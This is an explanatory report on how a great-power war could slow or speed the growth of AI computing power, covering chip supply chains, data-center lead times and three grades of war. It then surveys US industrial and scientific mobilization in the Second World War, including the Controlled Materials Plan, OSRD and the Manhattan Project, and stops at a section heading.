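# How a great-power war could change the growth of AI computing power and the timing of advanced AI

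## How AI computing power grows, and what a war could change

AI computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Its very fast growth since 2020 has driven much of the progress in AI. Compute depends on a few chip factories, most of them in Taiwan, on data centers that use as much electricity as a small city, and on a fairly small number of experts. A great-power war, meaning sustained fighting between major military powers such as the United States and China, could damage all of these. It could also lead governments to take them over, fund more of them and direct them toward a single goal. Damage would delay advanced AI, while mobilization might speed it up. The timing therefore depends largely on how many chips exist, how many arrive each quarter, and how long it takes to build the plants that make them.

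### What a frontier model needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general models of a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers as they go. They then run the trained model for users, which is called inference. Both take enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). The arithmetic used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI.

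Specialized AI chips, or accelerators, do this work. Nvidia's designs made up about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google and Amazon also design their own chips. A chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and the data center's other equipment roughly doubles the power needed per chip. By late 2025, the world's AI data centers had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand.

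Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, but how much less is in dispute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of ability had fallen about threefold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure at 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, counting improvements made after the main training phase. If algorithms improved that fast without more compute, losing the supply of chips would matter much less, but there is reason to doubt that they do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed key innovations from small models to measure what each contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. MIT FutureTech concludes in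 its summary of the work that most of the gain came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. If so, a war that froze the supply of chips would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

Moving researchers into a government project without also moving chips would achieve little. Researchers decide which experiments to run, but they need chips to run them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving customers. Researchers also increasingly rely on AI agents to write their code. The value of OpenAI researchers' use of such agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

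### One chip from wafer to data center

Companies like Nvidia, which employ tens of thousands of people, take a year or longer to design a leading AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They send the design files to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips in its fabs.

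There, machines coat a polished silicon disc 30 centimeters across with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch away material along the pattern. They repeat this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps, until the disc holds trillions of transistors. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Workers at another plant then cut the disc into rectangular chips, known as dies, and test them.

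A processor die can't be used for AI until it has memory beside it. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to the processor quickly enough. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring to make one working accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that the die leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before it ships. The accelerator then goes onto a board, the board into a server, and the server into a rack. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks.

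So if every fab stopped tomorrow, deliveries would carry on for roughly four months, provided the packaging plants kept working.

Some parts of this supply chain would be easier to divert to AI than others. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its leading-edge processor wafers. Most of the remaining wafers went into phones, personal computers and network equipment. A government could in principle redirect wafers from phone makers to AI. It could redirect far less high-bandwidth memory, because hardly anyone else buys it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of this memory that the industry expects to last through 2027.

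### Installed stock and new supply

Epoch AI reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with closer to sixfold in 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, its newest generation of chips.

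That rate describes new supply, the chips that arrive each quarter. The installed stock is the chips already in data centers, and a war could reduce one without affecting the other. Analysts measure both in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the standard in 2023 and 2024) that would have the same computing power on paper. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in all. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the rest were in transit or waiting to be installed.

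When supply grows this fast, most of the stock is new. Suppose that sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and that no chips wear out. The last twelve months of deliveries then make up 60 percent of all the compute in existence, and the last quarter alone makes up about 20 percent. The same assumptions give a rough idea of what an interruption would cost, with the stock on the first day of the war set at 1:

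| New supply during the war | Stock after one year | Stock after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Half of what the trend would have brought | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Stuck at the last prewar quarter's level | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Stops completely | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The model is crude. The real stock has grown somewhat faster than 2.5-fold a year. It about tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists growth of 2.6-fold in a year as of November 2026. Chips also wear out, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats retirements as small compared with the growth in deliveries. Still, the bottom row matters most, because even a total stop in production takes away none of the machines a country already has. After two years, that country would have about a sixth of the compute it would otherwise have had, but still as much as on the day the war began, which was enough to train the frontier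 models of that time.

Leading chips have typically dropped out of frontier training about four years after release, largely because better ones replaced them. If no new chips were available, existing ones could stay in frontier training for longer.

### Lead times

Lead time is the time between deciding to build something and being able to use it. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that lead times would soon slow the growth of compute, because each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the lead time. A lab can rent a few hundred chips within days, but it often needs a new data center to get hundreds of thousands and may need new chip factories to get tens of millions.

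| What the lab must do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab substantially | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

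From the top row to the bottom, investment rises by a factor of 10,000 and lead time by four to five years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment.

The essay also assumes that investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once, because returns on AI are uncertain. They fund one step, wait until the product is on sale, and look at the revenue before deciding whether to fund the next. The longer each step takes to build, the longer they wait. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year at the time. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would have arrived around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035. This estimate is uncertain. According to the essay, the effect could be half as large, and "enough political will" and a great deal of money up front might shorten the waits.

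So far the labs have not slowed down. By November 2026 Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both well above the 2.2-fold growth in the 2025 essay. Revenue grew faster than cautious investors had reason to expect. Anthropic's rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In August Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's construction program as a test case and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

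The chip industry as a whole has not kept up with OpenAI, which quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI grew faster by taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that if the two leading labs start with a fifth of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as chip production does. The 2025 essay looks wrong about how soon investors' caution would slow growth, but it may still be right that chip factories will limit it.

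War would shorten the delay from investors much more than the physical delays. A government that fears defeat does not wait for a product's revenue before paying for the next data center, so the investors' delay could disappear almost immediately. But ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines, and a fab then needs more time to install them and reduce its share of defective chips.

### What a state can redirect, and how fast

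The quickest way for a government to get more compute is to reassign chips that are already running. Operators would have to move software and data, which probably takes weeks or months, but nobody would have to build anything. Companies already do this by contract. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that its competitor xAI had built for itself. Much of the world's compute could be reassigned, because the five best-equipped frontier labs together probably used less than half of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. Companies use much of the rest to recommend videos and advertisements or to serve cloud customers. Only a few owners would have to agree or be compelled, since Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute. The United States has far more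 to reassign than China does. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But reassignment works only once, because it concentrates existing compute without adding any.

Building data centers comes next, and takes about two years for the largest sites and sometimes much less. A new data center is useful in a war only if there are chips to put in it. At the end of 2025, chips equivalent to some 4 to 8 million H100s had shipped but were not yet running, and faster construction would help clear a backlog like that. If a blockade cut off chip deliveries, new data centers would stand empty once the backlog was used up.

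Fabs take the longest to expand, with a major upgrade taking two years and a new plant four to five. If the Taiwanese plants stop, the only lasting remedy is more fab capacity, new packaging lines and enough memory, but many wars would end before the added fab capacity produced its first wafer.

### Three grades of war

The kind of war determines which of these routes stay open. The three grades of war considered here differ in the scale of the fighting and where bombs fall. Any of them could also involve cyberattacks and sabotage.

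1. A blockade or limited clash. One side stops ships and aircraft from reaching a place such as Taiwan, or the two sides exchange fire for days or weeks, and neither strikes the other's home territory. A blockade belongs here however long it lasts, as long as the fighting stays sporadic. The fabs may survive without a scratch and still ship nothing. Data centers elsewhere keep running, and builders keep building.

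2. A long conventional war. The powers fight for many months or years, and bases, ports and factories in the war zone become targets. Strikes on Taiwan fall under this grade; the American and Chinese homelands stay largely intact. New supply from the region may be gone for years, even after a peace. Both governments mobilize their industries, and data centers have to compete with shipyards and munitions plants for electricians, steel and power.

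3. A war with attacks on homelands or nuclear use. Here the installed stock itself is in danger. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026 it would stand near 50 million at the end of the year, so the loss of that one site would cost about 3 percent of it. Attacks on the power grid could idle many sites at once without touching a chip. The lead times above all assume a country with working roads, suppliers and electricity, and after a nuclear exchange none of them would hold.

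## American war production, 1940–1945

The United States devoted less than 2 percent of its output to war in 1939 and 40 percent in 1944. At the peak, its factories were making almost as many munitions as all the other countries in the war combined. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, warns against calling this a miracle. The country had abundant raw materials, millions of unemployed workers, and two oceans between its factories and enemy bombers. The buildup also took about three and a half years, from President Franklin Roosevelt's first big aircraft program in May 1940 to the peak of munitions output in November 1943. In that time the government rationed materials, converted existing factories and paid for new ones.

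### The slow start

American troops on maneuvers in 1939 and 1940 used broomsticks in place of rifles and trucks in place of tanks. In May 1940, with France collapsing, Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 military aircraft. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) recounts that the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to make that many. Factories made almost twice that number in 1944 alone.

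Mobilization produced little in its first year and a half. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that barely 5 percent of the government's inflation-adjusted defense spending from 1940 to the end of the war came before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Factories had built only one in twelve of the war's aircraft by then, and few of those were the big, expensive ones. Roosevelt had already gone through four mobilization agencies, and he created a fifth, the War Production Board, in January 1942.

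By the end of 1941, factory construction was much further along than war output. Spending on factory building was about $2 billion in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942, and it began to fall in the last quarter of 1942. Roughly two-fifths of the three-year total had therefore been spent by the end of 1941. Britain and France had also ordered aircraft and paid for some American plants themselves. Ilzetzki's records from aircraft plants suggest a lag of about nine months between paying for a building and using its floor space, so much of the money spent in 1941 only added usable space in 1942. If the United States had started building its first war plants after Pearl Harbor, output would probably have peaked well after the actual peak in November 1943.

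### Converting the car industry

The War Production Board, run by former Sears executive Donald Nelson, ended civilian car production in one of its first orders. The last car came off the line on 10 February 1942, nine weeks after Pearl Harbor. The industry employed more than 500,000 people and used 80 percent of the country's rubber and 13 percent of its copper, so the order freed workers and materials as well as factories. During the war, the car companies made more than half of all aircraft engines, 80 percent of tanks and tank parts, and 27,000 complete aircraft.

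Other industries followed. In February and May 1942 Nelson stopped production of more than 400 civilian goods that used iron and steel. International Silver, a tableware maker, switched to surgical instruments, automatic rifles and, at its peak, three million gasoline bombs a month. Nelson could compel any manufacturer to accept a war order and could requisition property. Everyone knew this, so he seldom had to use those powers in full. He also told buyers to negotiate contracts instead of inviting bids, which saved a great deal of time but did nothing to keep costs down.

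A factory can stop a production line in a day, but retooling it takes months. When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, its output fell from about 1.55 million cars to 400,000, even though the new product was also a car (Rockoff 2025, *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*). Retooling is not much quicker today. A Ford plant in Louisville took 8 to 10 months to switch from gasoline to electric cars (Denain and Rivière 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI).

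Some factory conversions were mistakes. Locomotive plants switched to making tanks when the armies needed locomotives more, and truck plants switched to airplanes, which led to a shortage of trucks. Nobody had yet added up what all the production plans would require, and the government also helped pay for new factories that had no prospect of getting the raw materials to run.

### Why priority ratings failed

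Until 1943 the government shared out scarce materials mainly through priority ratings. A buyer attached a rating to an order, and the supplier had to fill the highest-rated orders first. This works well when urgent orders are a small part of the total. A shipyard that needs one special pump can get it first, and other buyers wait only a little longer.

Priority ratings stop working when most orders are urgent. Suppose that mills can roll 100 tons of steel in a month and that buyers hold top ratings for 150 tons. The ratings can't determine which of them go without, because they all have the same one. If steel and copper mills fill these orders as they arrive, a shipyard might get steel plate but no copper for its motors, while a tank plant gets copper but no plate. Both are then left with half-finished goods and metal that the other could use. Officials can create a higher rating, but buyers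 soon ask for that one too. Buyers lose nothing by asking for the highest rating, so every manager has good reason to do so, and to order early and order extra.

Nelson made this worse in the spring of 1942 by letting the Army and Navy assign priority ratings to their own contracts. The services had set targets well above what industry could produce, and assigning ratings did not lower those targets.

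The results were visible by the summer. Time magazine reported that officials had issued priorities for 85 million tons of steel over the past year and that the War Production Board had little idea where much of it had gone. The steel industry was on course to produce 5 million tons less than its capacity. Robert Nathan, by then the board's head of planning, wanted to tear down some half-built structures to recover the materials.

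The board already had a second method, the Production Requirements Plan, under which each manufacturer applied directly to Washington for the materials it needed. This did give the board some totals, but the applications came separately from every level of the supply chain, from engine makers to the makers of their bolts, and officials had to reconcile them. Time called it an "every-producer-for-himself setup" that had been overwhelmed by its own red tape.

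### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an official who had come to the board from the Army and Navy Munitions Board, produced a replacement within six weeks of his arrival. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum, and left room to add others. It ran on a quarterly cycle:

1. Each subcontractor wrote a bill of materials, which listed how much of each metal went into one unit of its product, and sent it to its customer.
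2. The prime contractor, the firm that made the finished tank or ship, added its own needs and sent the total to the government agency that had placed the order. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen such agencies, including the War and Navy Departments and the office that supplied the Allies.
3. A committee of the War Production Board compared the agencies' claims with the metal that mills could deliver that quarter, and cut programs until the two matched.
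4. Each agency received an allotment, which was a permit to buy a set amount of metal. It divided this among its prime contractors, who kept what they needed and passed the rest down to their suppliers.

The third step is the important one. A rating gives a buyer a place in a queue of any length, while an allotment gives the buyer a share of a fixed quantity. If the committee forecast supply correctly, there was enough metal to fill every permit, and mills no longer had to ask whose order was more urgent. The cuts also came before work began, so fewer goods were left half-finished because one part was missing.

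Officials could also compare programs as different as destroyers and trucks by adding up the metal each required. Nearly every weapon used at least one of the three metals, so controlling them gave officials control over almost all weapons production. Permits passed from manufacturer to supplier along with the orders, so the bolt maker got steel for the same engines that the engine maker had permission to build.

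The plan required a huge amount of clerical work by thousands of people. It distinguished 13 categories of carbon steel and 10 of alloy steel, and a single shipyard could need 763 kinds of steel plate in a month. The armed services still decided how to divide their own large allotments. Disputes among agencies continued until May 1943, when Roosevelt gave authority over all of them to James Byrnes, a close ally who began with a staff of ten.

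Gropman judges that Eberstadt's plan worked well, and the logic supports that, but the plan can't explain most of the growth in output. It took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July, only four months before munitions production peaked, and the steepest growth came earlier, under the bad system it replaced. The plan probably cut waste and kept production in better balance near the peak, when there was less slack to make up for steel that went untracked.

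### How fast output grew

American factories made 5,865 aircraft in 1939 and 96,379 in 1944, growth of about 1.75-fold a year. The later aircraft were also much larger and more powerful. Tank production grew faster from a much smaller base, rising from 309 in 1940 to 29,500 in 1943, an average of more than fourfold a year. Germany built fewer tanks in the entire war than the United States built in 1943.

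Shipbuilders gained most from repetition. American yards launched the first Liberty ship, a cargo vessel with a simple, standard design, in September 1941 and built about 2,700 by the end of the war. The first ones took around 230 days each to build, and the average later fell to about 42.

Synthetic rubber took longer. Japan's conquests had cut off most natural rubber, and the United States had hardly any synthetic rubber industry to replace it. The German firm I.G. Farben had developed a suitable material in the late 1920s and licensed it to Standard Oil of New Jersey, but the United States lacked the plants to make it. The government paid for 97 percent of the plants' construction, and it still took four years to build up the industry.

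For several of these cases, Denain and Rivière compare the annual production multiplier before and after a sudden jump in demand. The multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. The last column below divides the multiplier after the jump by the multiplier before it.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
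| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| World output of FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

One estimate is that in the most comparable cases, demand shocks sped up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Differences in growth rates compound over time. Fighter output would have roughly doubled in three years at the earlier rate, but would have grown 22-fold at the wartime rate.

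Two of the six cases fall outside the range. Rubber is far above it because the industry began near zero, where a handful of new plants can multiply output several times over. Growth of 4.65-fold a year means a hundredfold increase in three years, which no large industry could achieve. Drones are below the range. FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and production for the Ukraine war began in small workshops with no factory lines and rose to more than 2 million a year. A multiplier of 1.32 looks far too low for that, unless the world total also counts a large civilian market that was growing slowly. The workshops are better evidence here than the multiplier, and they show that a simple product made from parts already on sale can go into production without waiting for a factory.

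Shells, by contrast, are an old product that had been selling at a steady low rate. Once the orders came, American and European output grew 1.7-fold a year, more slowly than American output of fighters or tanks in the 1940s. Neither the United States nor the European Union was at war, and neither shut down its car industry to make shells.

The Soviet figure may be the most relevant to a war that reaches the homeland. Soviet tank output nearly doubled each year even though Germany had occupied much of the western Soviet Union and wrecked many of its plants. This was the smallest speed-up among the three World War II weapons programs.

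### What set the pace

War production first drew on idle workers. About 8.1 million Americans were unemployed in 1940 and only 670,000 in 1944, while manufacturing employment rose from 10.2 million in 1939 to 16.6 million. Sources disagree about how much slack remained at the end of 1941. Gropman cites five million people still out of work, whereas Ilzetzki follows economists who think the economy had no spare capacity by then. Either way, labor became scarce during the war, and by 1944 the shortage of workers was the main limit on output.

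Even with this slack, total industrial output grew much more slowly than weapons production. It rose 45 percent between 1941 and 1944, compared with 38 percent in the peacetime boom of 1921 to 1924. Aircraft and tank production could grow so much faster because it took labor, metal and floor space from other goods. Such conversion can raise weapons output only until the civilian capacity that can be diverted runs out.

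Machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, were an early bottleneck. They were almost the only thing the government was rationing when Japan attacked. Every converted factory needed new ones, often built to make a single part of a single weapon, so toolmakers' output limited how many plants could switch to war production at the same time.

Mass production also required a stable design. Before the war, manufacturers built aircraft to each customer's detailed specifications. The Army Air Forces and the War Production Board agreed to buy standard models instead and send the finished aircraft to separate centers for modification. Factories could then keep their production lines running while the military continued to request changes. Design changes still caused trouble, especially for subcontractors, who had to make parts that fit an aircraft another company was redesigning.

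In some industries, building new plants replaced converting existing ones as the main source of growth. The floor space for making aircraft grew from 13 million square feet before the war to more than 167 million in 1943, an increase that conversion alone could not have supplied. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory now takes two years or more in a Western country, compared with 6 to 9 months in China at the fastest. They argue that output can't rise much above its existing trend until such plants open.

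### Did the war make factories more productive?

Economists have long used wartime aircraft and ships as the standard example of learning by doing, the idea that workers and managers get better at making something as they make more of it. One problem with this evidence is that the government sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so plants that were already good made more aircraft. Ilzetzki finds that the plants with the most accumulated experience had already been more productive before they gained it.

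He gets around the problem by using shifts in military strategy. When the generals wanted more bombers and fewer trainers, every bomber plant got more orders, whether or not it was well run. So he predicts demand for each production line from the output of all the other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. His monthly data cover 61 plants and 83 models. They include the hours of work that went into the last plane each plant delivered that month, and each plant's floor space, which he uses as a measure of its capital.

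An extra 1 percent of demand raised a production line's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. Output per hour rose about 60 percent more at plants that started closest to capacity than at other plants, and total factor productivity, meaning output for a given combination of labor and capital, rose about twice as much. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity", because a manager whose machines are already busy can't meet a new order just by adding a shift and has to find a better way to work.

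Managers at war plants replaced custom building with assembly lines, sent parts of the work to smaller feeder plants, and tried to keep people from quitting or staying home. In the typical plant, feeder plants' share of work hours rose from 10 to 30 percent. The evidence on assembly lines is weaker because it comes from counting the new methods that newspapers and company reports happened to mention.

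Field seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he finds that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, and by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. At the latter rate, productivity would have been almost a fifth lower by the end of the war. It had risen by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941.

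Field measures productivity across all of manufacturing. He adjusts the value that factories added for consumer prices, then compares it with hours worked and the stock of plant and equipment, including government-owned plants. He blames the fall in productivity mainly on sudden changes in what factories made, and partly on shortages, which led firms to hoard materials and caused production lines to stop and start.

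His example of two bombers shows how both findings can be true. A plant makes B-24s and gets steadily better at it. It then stops and retools for the B-29, which is bigger and at first very expensive to make. Costs again fall month by month. The plant is improving at almost any time it is running, but productivity may still fall over the whole period, because each change of product leaves the plant idle for a while and makes part of what the workers learned useless.

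Ilzetzki compares production lines with one another in the same month and treats each redesigned aircraft as a new model. This is a good way to isolate the effect of demand, but it leaves out anything that hurt all plants equally, such as a national copper shortage, and most of the disruption from switching models. Productivity did rise in his overall totals. From the start of 1942, aircraft output grew about 3.5-fold on roughly 2.5 times the labor and floor space. But many plants were just starting up in January 1942, so part of that gain may have come from early confusion wearing off.

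Field acknowledges a weakness in his own numbers. Bombers had no market price, so adjusting for inflation requires guessing how many B-24s one B-29 was worth. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was also three times as useful, bomber prices had not risen and productivity looks much better. He therefore puts more weight on the comparison of 1941 with 1948, when factories were mostly making civilian goods. That comparison is good evidence that the war did little lasting good for manufacturing, but weaker evidence about how efficient factories were in 1943.

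The speed of a mobilization depends more on which of the two kinds of demand factories face than on whether the average effect is positive or negative. A government that asks factories for more of what they already make can expect something like Ilzetzki's gains. If it asks for a new product, it should expect to lose months of output first, and most of what people learned making the old product won't carry over. Little of what people learned in war production carried over to peacetime either. Rockoff calls the Liberty ship the canonical case of a production method that nobody needed after the war.

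## Moving scientists to war work: the OSRD and the Manhattan Project

American scientists moved to war work faster than American factories did. In October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, weapons output was still small, but 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists had already taken part in military research (Gross and Sampat, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, 2022). The scientists worked as civilians, mostly under contracts between the government and their universities or employers.

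### Research by contract

On 12 June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, proposed to Roosevelt a committee of scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt agreed, and the National Defense Research Committee started work that summer with eight members and no other staff. In June 1941 Roosevelt placed it inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush in charge. Congress funded the OSRD, which added medical research and could pay for engineering as well as laboratory work.

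The committee decided at its first meeting to pay outside laboratories instead of building its own. This was radical because the federal government had paid for hardly any outside research except in agriculture. The members surveyed universities to learn who worked where and with what equipment. They then gave each problem to the institution that needed the fewest new people and machines to solve it, and put speed ahead of cost. They could review a project within a week and send a letter of intent, so work began weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. A typical contract ran for about six months, named a problem and a date for the final report, and left the method to the researchers.

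Several companies refused to sign the first contracts, which let the government decide who would own any invention. They feared that they would lend their best people at cost and that competitors would then get licenses to the results. After long negotiations, the committee gave most firms the first right to patent what they invented, and the government took a free license for defense purposes.

OSRD spent $6.2 million in its first fiscal year, $39.6 million in its second and $142.5 million in its third. In all, it spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. The agency itself never had more than about 1,500 people.

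Radar was the OSRD's largest program. In the fall of 1940, British scientists brought the United States the cavity magnetron, a device that generates powerful microwaves and makes precise, compact radar possible. About 20 scientists began work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 10 November. By January they were testing radar sets on the roof, and in February the Army asked them for experimental sets for its planes. Their lab, which they called the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose, grew to nearly 4,000 people.

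Penicillin was another success, though researchers were wrong about which approach would work. OSRD backed an effort to make the drug synthetically, and some scientists promised results within months, but they never succeeded during the war. Drug companies meanwhile learned to grow the natural mold in bulk. Their output rose from about 40 million units a month in 1942, enough for 40 patients, to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough for 650,000.

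### The bomb: people, housing and secrecy

OSRD also ran the early research on the atomic bomb. In October 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to go ahead. Nobody knew how best to make the material for a bomb, so by May 1942 researchers were pursuing five methods at once. In December 1942 a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, but their reactor would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Most of the remaining work was industrial. The Army's Manhattan Project, which had already begun building plants, took over OSRD's contracts in May 1943.

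| | MIT radar laboratory | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Go-ahead | November 1940 | October 1941 |
| First laboratory result | January 1941 | December 1942 |
| First weapon or military request | February 1941 (Army asks for trial sets) | July 1945 (first test) |
| Staff at the peak | about 3,900 | 125,310 |
| Cost | over $100 million in all | $111 million in the peak month, $2.2 billion in all |

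The radar team had a head start from the British magnetron and could test its first radar sets with equipment that one laboratory could assemble. The bomb project had to build an industry before it could test a bomb. Its scientists took 14 months to achieve a chain reaction, and its builders and operators then took another 31 months to produce a bomb.

Few Manhattan Project workers were scientists. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses a declassified personnel report to show that employment peaked in June 1944, less than two years after the Army set up the project. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, and its related sites had at most a couple of thousand people on their payroll. Most of the project's other workers built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State.

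The Army built towns for the Manhattan Project's workers. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge had 75,000 residents and Hanford 50,000, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*. Neither town appeared on maps, and recruiters said almost nothing about the work. Bill Wilcox, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* on why people joined, asked at his interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret. Many came for the job itself. Robert Bubenzer, a supervisor at Hanford, later remembered life there as "almost like being in prison", with barbed wire, heavy drinking and some husbands and wives living apart.

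Workers often left the Manhattan Project, and the government could not make them stay, though it could keep them from knowing what they were making. Among construction workers, monthly turnover averaged 20 percent at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge, and three Hanford workers resigned for every one the managers fired. Turnover was lower among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants, but 6.6 percent a month still meant about 79 departures a year for every 100 jobs. Contractors therefore made around 610,000 hires by the end of 1946 to fill a workforce that never passed 126,000. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended.

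Background checks were another large task. By 1942, the FBI was receiving 110,000 name-check requests a month for the whole war effort. The Manhattan Project turned away many applicants to Hanford and Oak Ridge, but it did not require American citizenship. Enrico Fermi, who led the team behind the Chicago reactor, was an Italian citizen while the United States was at war with Italy. The US Department of Energy's history of the project says Britain sent scientists to every project facility.

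### Draft boards and a list of 400,000 names

The government was drafting scientists while also recruiting them for war research. Local boards decided who went into the army, and working on a war project exempted a man only if he was hard to replace. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Draft and the Bomb (1942)*, describes letters in which OSRD officials had to persuade boards that young physicists were doing vital work without revealing what the work was. They told one official in Missouri that a man was a "cyclotron engineer" on one of the agency's most important projects. Anyone who collected enough of these letters could have worked out what kind of project needed such people.

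In September 1942 Norman Hilberry, a manager at the Chicago laboratory, also argued that even junior assistants there understood the general aim of the work, so the secret could get out if the Army sent one to the front and the enemy captured him. The following month General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, authorized what amounted to automatic deferments for its staff. To do so he had to tell draft officials that a very large and very secret project existed.

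Scientists elsewhere often had their skills used less well. The Army and 31 scientific societies later sent out 134,598 questionnaires and got about half of them back, including 15,157 from scientists and engineers who had served in uniform. Delo (1948), in *Scientists in Uniform, World War II*, reports that the services made poor or no use of the technical skills of 48 percent of those they had drafted, compared with 23 percent of those who had entered with a direct commission as officers. Part of that gap is probably because the services tended to offer commissions to people they already had a job for. Some respondents also rated their own assignments, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But when civil and mechanical engineers answered the same question about civilian and military work, 86 percent said that civilian employers had used their skills well, and 50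 percent said that the military had.

In 1940 planners began the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, a punch-card index that should have helped place scientists in war work. In January 1941 Roosevelt wrote to its director, in a letter later sold by Swann Galleries, that he was glad to hear it was working out so well. The roster grew to about 400,000 names, but it was useful only if the people assigning recruits consulted it and could judge what they read. Interviewers at Army reception centers seldom had any training in science, and they filled whatever vacancies they had that day. OSRD's leaders mostly found researchers through people they knew.

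The government was slow to fix this. Delo warned in 1948 that it would use much the same methods in a new war. According to Physics Today's *Physicists and Military Mobilization* (1950), the draft was calling up 50,000 men a month by September 1950, during the Korean War, and officials had still not issued specific rules for deferring people by occupation.

### What the spending did for invention

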